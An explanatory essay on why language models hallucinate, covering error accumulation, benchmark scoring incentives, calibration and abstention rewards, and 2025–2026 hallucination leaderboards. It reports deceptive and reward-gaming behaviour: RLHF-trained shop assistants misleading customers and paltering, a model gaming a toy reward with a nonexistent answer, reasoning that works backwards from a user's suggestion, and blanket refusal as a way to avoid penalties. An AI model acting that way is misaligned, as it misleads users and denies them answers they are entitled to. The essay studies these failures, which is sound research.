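A model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets it handle a task ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that progress which looks slow on short tests can be fast on long tasks. They also warn that success at their artificial task does not guarantee success at real ones, where a model has many more possible actions.

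Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that models fail on repetitive tasks such as long arithmetic because small inaccuracies in attention add up until they cross a threshold and the model produces the wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, which roughly represent the noise in each step and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some exceptions. If they are right, these errors come from the transformer itself, but the fault is a matter of degree, and Raju and Netrapalli reduced it just by changing the prompts.

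### How written reasoning adds computation

LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a language model's reasoning is primitive because it spends a constant amount of computation on each token. He added that the total is proportional to the number of tokens it produces. A model therefore does more computation if it writes more before answering. At 6.4 billion operations per token, Llama-3.2-3B would perform at least 64 trillion operations over 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The extra tokens also let it perform more steps in sequence, because each one passes through all the layers again and can build on what the model has already written.

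Sikka and Sikka doubt that this removes the limit, arguing that each step still involves the same limited operation. They describe their view as intuition and promise a fuller analysis. Their objection isn't decisive, because a computer processor also does only a little work in each cycle and solves large problems by running for many cycles.

Their other objection is that a hard problem may need far more tokens than developers allow. This is true of some problems. Checking every route through 20 cities would take Llama over nine million tokens, even if it spent only one operation on each route. They also cite an Apple study in which reasoning models failed on large versions of the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and 20 take more than a million. Sinha and colleagues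 reply that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before they went wrong, so they failed at carrying out the plan rather than at working out what to do.

A model can also write a program and have a computer run it. The Tower of Hanoi needs only a few lines of code, and Held and Karp's method for 20 cities needs a few dozen. According to an opinion piece in Financial Express, this only moves the problem, because the model still has to decide when to use a program and how to describe the task to it. A model may fail to identify a sum as too hard and so never use a program. That risk is real, but it is different from lacking the computation to do the sum. Developers can reduce it by training models to use programs for any task that involves arithmetic, even if it looks easy.

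### The length of tasks that models complete

If errors had to multiply as LeCun described, and only a major redesign could reduce them, models should have stayed poor at long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures performance on long tasks with a "time horizon". It gives models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have been timed on. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

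METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for its GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough, so the true figure could be much higher.

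The horizon grew about sixtyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Under LeCun's assumptions, the error rate per minute of human work would have had to fall by the same factor. The growth in horizons is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the formula's error rate is fixed, though it doesn't disprove the formula itself. Newer models also reason at length and are better at using programs. Their core is still a trained next-token predictor, though a critic could call these changes a redesign.

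A success rate of 50% is also far too low for much real work. If failures came at a constant rate and were permanent, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes:

16 hours × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.23 hours

That figure is an illustration, not a METR measurement. Software is also an unusually favourable subject, because a model can run its code, detect the failure and try again. A model that gives the wrong birthplace in a biography gets no such signal.

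### Errors that the model does not notice

Correcting an error depends on detecting it. Sinha and colleagues told models without built-in reasoning to check their answers after each turn, but this only partly prevented earlier mistakes from causing more. Taking the most common of several answers helped only slightly on the addition task, but Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. Like semantic entropy, this method misses errors that a model makes every time.

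As an invented example, suppose a model reasons through 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. If it never corrects a mistake, the whole chain is correct 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of the time. If it catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, the figure rises to about 95%. Now suppose that a fifth of its mistakes come from things it has learned wrongly, and that it never catches these. It then fixes only 72% of all its mistakes, and the chain is correct about 87% of the time. More checking of the same kind can't catch the mistakes that come from wrong learning, but a source outside the model might.

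Longer reasoning also gives a model more text in which to make mistakes. Hägele and colleagues found that longer attempts at the same question gave more random answers without being much more accurate. The written steps also may not be the ones that produced the answer, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a result the user had suggested. A reader may therefore find each step plausible and still accept a false conclusion.

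Word-by-word generation can also steer a model towards a false answer early, as the opening "Tomas Wrede was born on" did. Peng and colleagues add that one early mistake can lead to further false statements, because the model has to continue from it. LeCun wants systems to plan an answer before putting it into words. A reasoning model can already do something similar by using its preliminary text to consider whether it knows the date.

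## How grading and later training reward guessing

In the second half of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often teaches models to guess at the rare facts they failed to learn in pretraining, because the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for admitting ignorance. Post-training could instead teach models to say "I don't know" about those facts.

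### Why guessing wins

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing never lowers a model's expected score. If its best answer has a chance *p* of being right, giving that answer earns *p* points on average, and abstaining earns zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is strictly better if the right answer is on a finite list of plausible ones, since at least one of them must then have some chance of being right. A guess at Tomas Wrede's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. The proof also covers models with a search engine, which must still guess or abstain when a search finds nothing conclusive.

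Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the other 400. The second guesses and gets 40 of them right, so it outscores the first model 640 to 600, even though it gives 360 wrong answers and the first gives none.

Kalai and colleagues want existing tests changed so that they no longer reward guessing, because they doubt that adding one more hallucination test would be enough. If guessing raises a model's score by 4 points on each of nine existing tests and lowers it by 20 points on a new one, its average across the ten still rises by 1.6 points.

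Kalai and colleagues accept in OpenAI's summary of the paper that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence models indirectly, because developers keep the training methods and model versions that score well. The paper does not measure how strong that influence is. Grading affects a model more directly when it serves as the training signal. To train models to reason, developers commonly have a program check each final answer and reward the model only if it is correct, a method that *RL-ARC* (2026) describes as standard.

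### A price for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to announce the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, then a model with a chance *p* of being right can expect:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold *t*, the tester sets k/(1 + k) equal to *t* and solves for *k*:

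k = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which does not fit its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. Other thresholds give these expected scores:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Answering when 60% sure | Answering when 90% sure |
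|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and Kalai and colleagues cite India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. They go further by proposing that each question state its confidence threshold. Otherwise, developers would have to guess how cautious the tester wants a model to be, and no single model could be best for every tester. A model that is told the threshold can do well at every level by abstaining more as the threshold rises. Testers can check for this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking it for a probability.

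*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations and recommends building them from existing benchmarks.

Telling a model to answer only when it knows is not enough if training has not taught it to follow that instruction. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 this instruction and asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

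Developers may also be reluctant to adopt the scheme. At a threshold of 0.9, a model that answers every question and gets 89% right scores −0.1 per question, worse than a model that never answers. That ranking is correct for a user who needs 90% reliability, but few developers would want to publish it.

Confidence thresholds are also hard to apply to long answers. Kalai and colleagues count an answer as an error if it contains even one falsehood, though they suggest that degrees of error would suit a biography better. Suppose a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Under a threshold of 0.75 for the whole answer, the model should therefore write nothing, but it could write all 20 claims if the same threshold applied to each one separately.

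### How common benchmarks score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to find out how widespread the problem is. Eight came from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields.

Nine of the ten tests give no credit for "I don't know". They include multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two mathematics tests, and SWE-bench, which scores an admission of failure the same as a faulty program.

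The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Language-model graders also sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct, which adds another incentive to bluff.

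Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, based on the confidence that models state after answering. Kalai and colleagues object that this does not measure hallucination. A model that invented every answer and gave each one 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

The survey covers the tests that get the most attention, which are the ones that matter to the argument. But ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the full HELM collection contains hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". The survey also leaves unclear how much these ten encourage models to invent facts such as birthdays. Many of them set mathematics or programming problems, where a model can often work out the answer. A developer who rewarded persistence on such problems might not want the model to guess at facts, and the survey can't show how far rewarding the first encourages the second.

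### What rewards do to a model's confidence

The best-known sign that post-training can harm calibration is that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, became less well calibrated during reinforcement learning.

A simple example shows how a reward for correctness could have this effect. Suppose a question has two options, and a well-calibrated model gives option A a probability of 0.6. If it picks at random according to its probabilities, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always picks A, it will be right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is no more likely to be right than before. The penalty used in pretraining, by contrast, is lowest when the probability stays at 0.6.

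OpenAI's measurements can't show whether this happened to GPT-4. They also cover only questions with the options A to D, so they don't show whether the model had become less willing to say "I don't know".

Later training can make models more or less truthful, depending on what it rewards. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human or automatic ratings reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They also cite Gekhman and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model on new facts could lower its hallucination rate at first and raise it later.

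### The Bullshit Index

Some training rewards answers that please people. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how this training affects the link between what a model registers as true and what it asserts. That link is the second part of the functional test for regard for truth.

They measured the link with a Bullshit Index. For each statement, they recorded the model's belief *p*, which is the probability it gives to the statement when asked about it in a multiple-choice question. They also recorded its claim *y*, which is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. The index is one minus the size of the correlation *r* between the two:

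BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs for statements claimed as true and as false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements claimed as true. In this invented example, a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1:

| What the model claims about the four statements | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
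| true, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| false, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The first row describes an honest speaker, the second a liar and the third a bullshitter. The honest speaker and the liar get the same low score because their claims depend on their beliefs, as in Frankfurt's account, so only the sign of *r* separates them. A sincere mistake also leaves the index low, because the model claimed what it believed.

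Liang and colleagues applied the index to a simulated online shop. The assistant had information about three products, and the customer could see only their prices. The customer asked for a particular feature, and the researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product: that it had the feature, that it lacked it, or nothing either way. This gave 3,600 scenarios. They compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature:

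| Assistant's information | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

In one conversation, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before the training, Llama-2-7b replied that one of the three sets was not OLED and that the information for the other two did not specify the screen type. After the training, it suggested that those two might offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

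The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. Both models still claimed the feature more often when the product had it, so they were not completely indifferent to the truth. The training also made the assistant more popular, and over 80% of its replies received the top rating.

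Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, also became more common and did more harm to customers' choices. A detector of falsehoods would miss it. The experiments used another language model to judge which replies were misleading. Its judgments matched those of the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the human judges often disagreed with one another.

The shop experiment is good evidence that a badly chosen reward can weaken a model's regard for truth. It does not show that all training on human feedback does so, because its raters could not check the replies they judged. A rater who later learned that the television was not OLED would presumably have given a lower score.

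Liang and colleagues also report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a different set of scenarios. I put little weight on those figures.

The scenarios included only products with a known flaw, so the truth varied too little between scenarios for a correlation to show much. The correlations printed beside the scores also do not match those scores under the paper's own definition.

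### Paying a model for honest confidence

If rewards can weaken the link between belief and assertion, other rewards might strengthen it. Damani, Puri and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the reward, where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

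reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a penalty that the weather forecaster Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence loses 1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports a confidence of 1, its expected reward is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. If it reports 0.6, its expected reward is 0.6 × (1 − 0.16) − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36, the highest possible for that answer. In general, a model with a chance *p* of being right does best by reporting *p*, and its expected reward is then p². Since p² rises with *p*, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

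The choice of penalty matters. A logarithmic penalty, like the one in pretraining, also favours honest reports, but it has no upper limit. With a 10% chance of being right, an honest model can expect:

0.1 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.23

The model would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong, with zero confidence, and earn 0. Damani and colleagues saw this in a multiple-choice toy task. Under the logarithmic penalty, the model almost always named an option that did not exist and gave it zero confidence, so its calibration error and accuracy were both 0. Under the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of only 0.02.

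*RL-ARC*, from October 2026, builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. That could help when a model expresses doubt halfway through a calculation and then presents the result as certain.

A model trained this way reports its confidence but still answers every question instead of abstaining. Either the user has to ignore an answer marked "10% confident", or software has to withhold answers below a confidence threshold.

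### Paying a model to abstain

*TruthRL* (2025) compares two ways of scoring answers during reinforcement learning. Both give 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a hallucination. The binary scheme also gives −1 for an abstention, while the ternary scheme gives 0 and so rewards abstention over hallucination. The ternary scheme is the same as Kalai and colleagues' scoring at a threshold of 0.5.

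The training method scores several answers to the same question and compares each score with the average. Suppose a model produces one hallucination and one abstention. Under the binary scheme, both score −1, which is also the average, so the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the ternary scheme, the hallucination scores −1 and the abstention scores 0. The average is −0.5, so training makes the abstention more likely and the hallucination less likely.

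If every answer in the group is a hallucination, all the scores are again equal and the model learns nothing from them. A model that never says "I don't know" therefore has to learn the phrase another way, such as from written examples, before the reward can strengthen it.

### Too much caution, and new subjects

Rewarding abstention can make a model refuse too often. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but can't tell which of its answers are right. At a threshold of 0.75, it loses an average of 0.6 points per question by answering, so its best policy is to refuse every question, which avoids falsehoods but makes it useless. The reward can teach a model to refuse selectively only if something inside the model separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. In the toy task, the model failed in a related way, avoiding the penalty by giving up on the task.

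Real models have such a signal, but it is imperfect and often specific to one subject. When Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict their own success on trivia, the probabilities were often badly off for mathematics and programming. RLCR does not rule this out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that RLCR's guarantee holds only on average, for questions like those in training, and only if training finds the best possible solution. It describes RLCR as an incentive for calibration and says developers still have to verify that calibration on new data.

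Poor transfer can lower a model's score. Suppose training on geography has taught a model to be 80% confident only when it is right 80% of the time, but its answers about medicine at that confidence are right only half the time. At a threshold of 0.75, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. The model would answer the medical questions because 80% confidence implies an average score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, but it would actually average 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because the error is in the model's confidence.

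### Can incentives change a system that completes patterns?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole approach. They argue from three main premises that hallucination comes from the transformer itself, so rewards can change only how it appears on the surface.

The first is their earlier claim that a transformer cannot abstain because it must always produce another token. But they also say here that abstention can be a learned pattern, "just another token sequence" that a suitable context triggers. If so, the dispute is about whether the right contexts trigger it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, unfamiliar names strengthened features that led the model to decline to answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) later examined the choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models from five families.

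Their second premise is that a model has no representation of its own ignorance. They argue that a low probability means only that the text offers little precedent for a continuation, and that a model cannot distinguish a rare fact from a missing one. They call this probability a statistical variable rather than an epistemic one. They may be right, but a statistical signal is still useful if it differs often enough between right and wrong answers, as semantic entropy and many probes do. If a model abstains on both rare and missing facts because it cannot distinguish them, it loses some right answers but states no extra falsehoods.

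Contrary to the third premise, rewards can change a network's representations as well as its behaviour, because reinforcement learning adjusts the weights that produce those representations. Changing a benchmark leaves them unchanged. Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that reinforcement learning can't add a birthday the model never saw, but a model doesn't need the birthday to answer "I don't know."

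Even if all three premises were true, their conclusion would be too strong. A model with no sense of its own ignorance could still learn to answer every question with "I don't know", and would then never hallucinate. The premises would show only that incentives could not remove the false answers without also removing the right ones.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence comes from the Licensing Oracle, outside software that checks a model's answers against a database and blocks those it can't confirm. In tests with questions about philosophers and American rivers, it let no false answers through. This shows that an outside check can be enough, but not that it is the only remedy. Ackermann and Emanuilov also write that hallucination persisted when incentives favoured abstention, which would count directly against Kalai and colleagues, but they give no figures and do not describe training a model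 with a reward for abstaining.

They also misstate the argument they criticize, since Kalai and colleagues use incentives to explain why hallucinations persist, not how they arise. A different kind of network trained on the same text and graded the same way would face the same pressures.

An experiment could train two copies of one model on the same questions, one with ordinary grading and one with a penalty for wrong answers, and then test both on new subjects. If the second copy had learned abstention only as a surface pattern, it would drop right and wrong answers at the same rate. A model that was right 60% of the time and abstained at random on half of 100 questions would give 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so its accuracy on the questions it answered would still be 60%. If the model had learned to use a signal of its own ignorance, that accuracy would rise. *TruthRL* reports a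 partial test, in which abstention under the ternary reward rose throughout training for one group of questions and fell for another. This is hard to explain if the model had learned only a general habit of refusing.

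## How often the most advanced models state falsehoods

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark, already takes points away for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. It was developed for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. Other tests measure different kinds of error or treat "I don't know" differently, so a model can lead one ranking and do badly in another.

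### Hard questions without any help

The first version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Software wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has one short, exact answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The grader, a language model, marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the tested model responds that it is not certain of the value, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

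Models get no documents or search tools, so they must rely on what they learned in training. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. A model's error rate on this set should therefore be much higher than on everyday questions.

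Artificial Analysis reports two measures of error. The net score, which it first called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100:

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

A rate of 80% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 80% of the time and otherwise gave a partial answer or abstained. The share of all its responses that were wrong is therefore lower if it answered any questions correctly. In the first results, from November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 81%, so wrong answers made up 0.81 × 61%, or about 49%, of its responses. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, answered just 16% correctly, but its rate was 26%,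 so about 22% of its responses were wrong.

A low rate alone is weak evidence that a model is useful. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* board, at 1%. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the first results. Only three of those models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

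### Two models with nearly the same score

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

At the start of November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct responses on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of correct responses minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so 22% of its responses were wrong. Its hallucination rate, the proportion of the remaining 32% that were wrong, was therefore 22/32, or about 69%.

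Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. Suprmind, an AI vendor, lists it at 48.3% correct. If that figure is right, about 2% of Argon's responses were wrong, and its net score was also about 46. This fits its place on the leaderboard, just below Fable 5.1, which came third.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the highest net score, 54, and a rate of 11%. Those two numbers determine the rest: it must have answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Rounded to whole numbers, the results on 100 typical questions would be:

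| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Share of definite answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

The last column counts only responses that the grader marked right or wrong. It is probably the most useful figure for someone who has received a definite answer to a question this hard. About one in four such answers from Fable 5.1 is false.

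Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, but Argon had a lower hallucination rate than Carbon. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless described Carbon in its headline as the model least likely to hallucinate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI released newer models later in November, including Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### One set of answers, several rankings

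*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), from researchers at Google, scores abstention differently. It is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of attempted questions that it gets right. If *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *a* is the share attempted, the score is:

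F1 = 2c / (1 + a)

Under this formula, a guess raises a model's expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F1 of 0.72 therefore gains from any guess with more than a 36% chance of being right. AA-Omniscience's net score rewards a guess only if that chance is above 50%, and a test that counts only correct answers rewards any guess.

The effect on rankings can be large. This table scores the same November results under five rules, treating partial answers as not attempted:

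| Scoring rule | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| F1, as in SimpleQA Verified | 72 | 72 | 64 |
| Net score (a wrong answer costs 1 point) | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| A wrong answer costs 3 points | 2 | 45 | 42 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 69% | 11% | 4% |

Fable 5.1 ranks first if wrong answers carry no penalty and last if each one loses three points. The fourth row may be unfair to it, because it might have abstained more often if the prompt had specified the larger penalty. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the prompt states that abstaining is better than being wrong but not by how much. This is why Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the confidence threshold.

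### Summaries, documents and long conversations

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified mainly detect fabrication. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, tests for unfaithfulness by giving a model a document and asking for a summary based only on it. A second model checks whether the summary contains anything the document does not support. Vectara's hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail this check, so it can't be compared with Artificial Analysis's rate. Many models had rates of a few per cent or less on the short documents Vectara used until late 2025. Vectara then switched to a harder set, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, on which several leading models had rates above 10%.

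FACTS, from Google DeepMind, began in 2024 as a test of whether long answers stay faithful to a given document. Its graders first reject any answer that doesn't properly address the user's request, so a model can't score well by saying almost nothing. In December 2025, Google expanded it into four tests covering documents, knowledge from training, web search and questions about images. A model's overall score is the average of the four.

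*HalluHard* (2026) is closer to how professionals use chatbots. It starts from 950 questions about court cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, and continues each one over several turns. The model has to cite sources for its factual claims, and a grading system looks up those sources to check that they exist and support what the model wrote. Even the best system in the original study, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Opus 4.5 is now an old model, but the result shows that web search did not eliminate hallucination.

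Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, did well on some of these measures and poorly on others. Google reported that it scored 72% on SimpleQA Verified, far ahead of its main rivals. At its launch it also had the highest net score on AA-Omniscience, 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed mainly to its accuracy. But its hallucination rate on the same test was 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The model knew a lot but rarely admitted it when it didn't know something. Vectara also found unsupported statements in 13.6% of its summaries.

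### Why OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor

Newer models sometimes hallucinate more than older ones. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about public figures. The rate for its predecessor, o1, was 16%. A smaller model released at the same time as o3, o4-mini, reached 48%. All three were reasoning models, and critics took the results as a sign that hallucination was getting worse.

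In the same results, o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI said this was because o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, but that it needed more research to understand the result. The explanation doesn't fit o4-mini as well, which was less accurate than o1. OpenAI suggested that smaller models know less about the world and so tend to hallucinate more.

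Claude Fable 5.1 repeated o3's pattern on a smaller scale. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, it answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Wrong answers therefore rose from about 22.0% of all responses (0.636 × 34.6) to about 23.8% (0.726 × 32.8). Right and wrong answers both increased by 1.8 points, so the net score stayed the same. A user who can't check the answers might well prefer the older model.

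### Two large falls in 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro hallucinated much less than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. By March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* board listed Gemini 3 Pro at 56% correct with a net score of 16, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 55% with a net score of 33. Wrong answers fell from 40% of all responses to 22%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points, which puts it at about 50%.

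Gemini 3.1 Pro probably became more selective about which questions it answered, rather than more cautious in general. Gemini 3 Pro gave right or wrong answers to 96% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 77%. Per 100 questions, if the new model had withheld 19 of those 96 answers at random, it would have lost about 11 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Instead, it gave 1 fewer right answer and 18 fewer wrong ones. Some signal must have helped it separate answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong, unless Google also trained it on enough new facts to replace the right answers it withheld.

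OpenAI's models showed a similar change. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Both figures come from the first version of the test, with the models at maximum reasoning effort. They imply that wrong answers fell by about half as a share of all responses, whatever Sol's accuracy was.

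OpenAI's own test showed a similar change in the hallucination rate but at a very different level. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the company's Astra announcement. The first copies gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Later that day, the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day they had returned to the original values. OpenAI said that results vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test setup, and that it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimates.

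Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card, OpenAI's technical document for the model, gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. Outsiders therefore can't tell why the rate is 4% on this test and 51% on AA-Omniscience. OpenAI's questions may be easier, or OpenAI may have included correct answers in the denominator, which would lower the rate considerably.

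Between November 2025 and September 2026, the best net score on the first version of the test rose from 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, to 44, for GPT-6 Astra at its "high" setting. Developers have reached high scores both by making models that know more and by making models that abstain more often when they don't know. When Claude Fable 5 set a record in June 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the record to the model's accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate.

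### What falling rates show about the design

There is no sign that Google replaced the transformer between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the fall in hallucination does not support the case for a new paradigm. *Gemini Takes the Lead* describes the newer model as a mixture-of-experts transformer, a common variant that uses only part of the network for each token. A hallucination rate near 90% is therefore not an unavoidable result of using a transformer, since a transformer with the same accuracy had a rate of about 50%.

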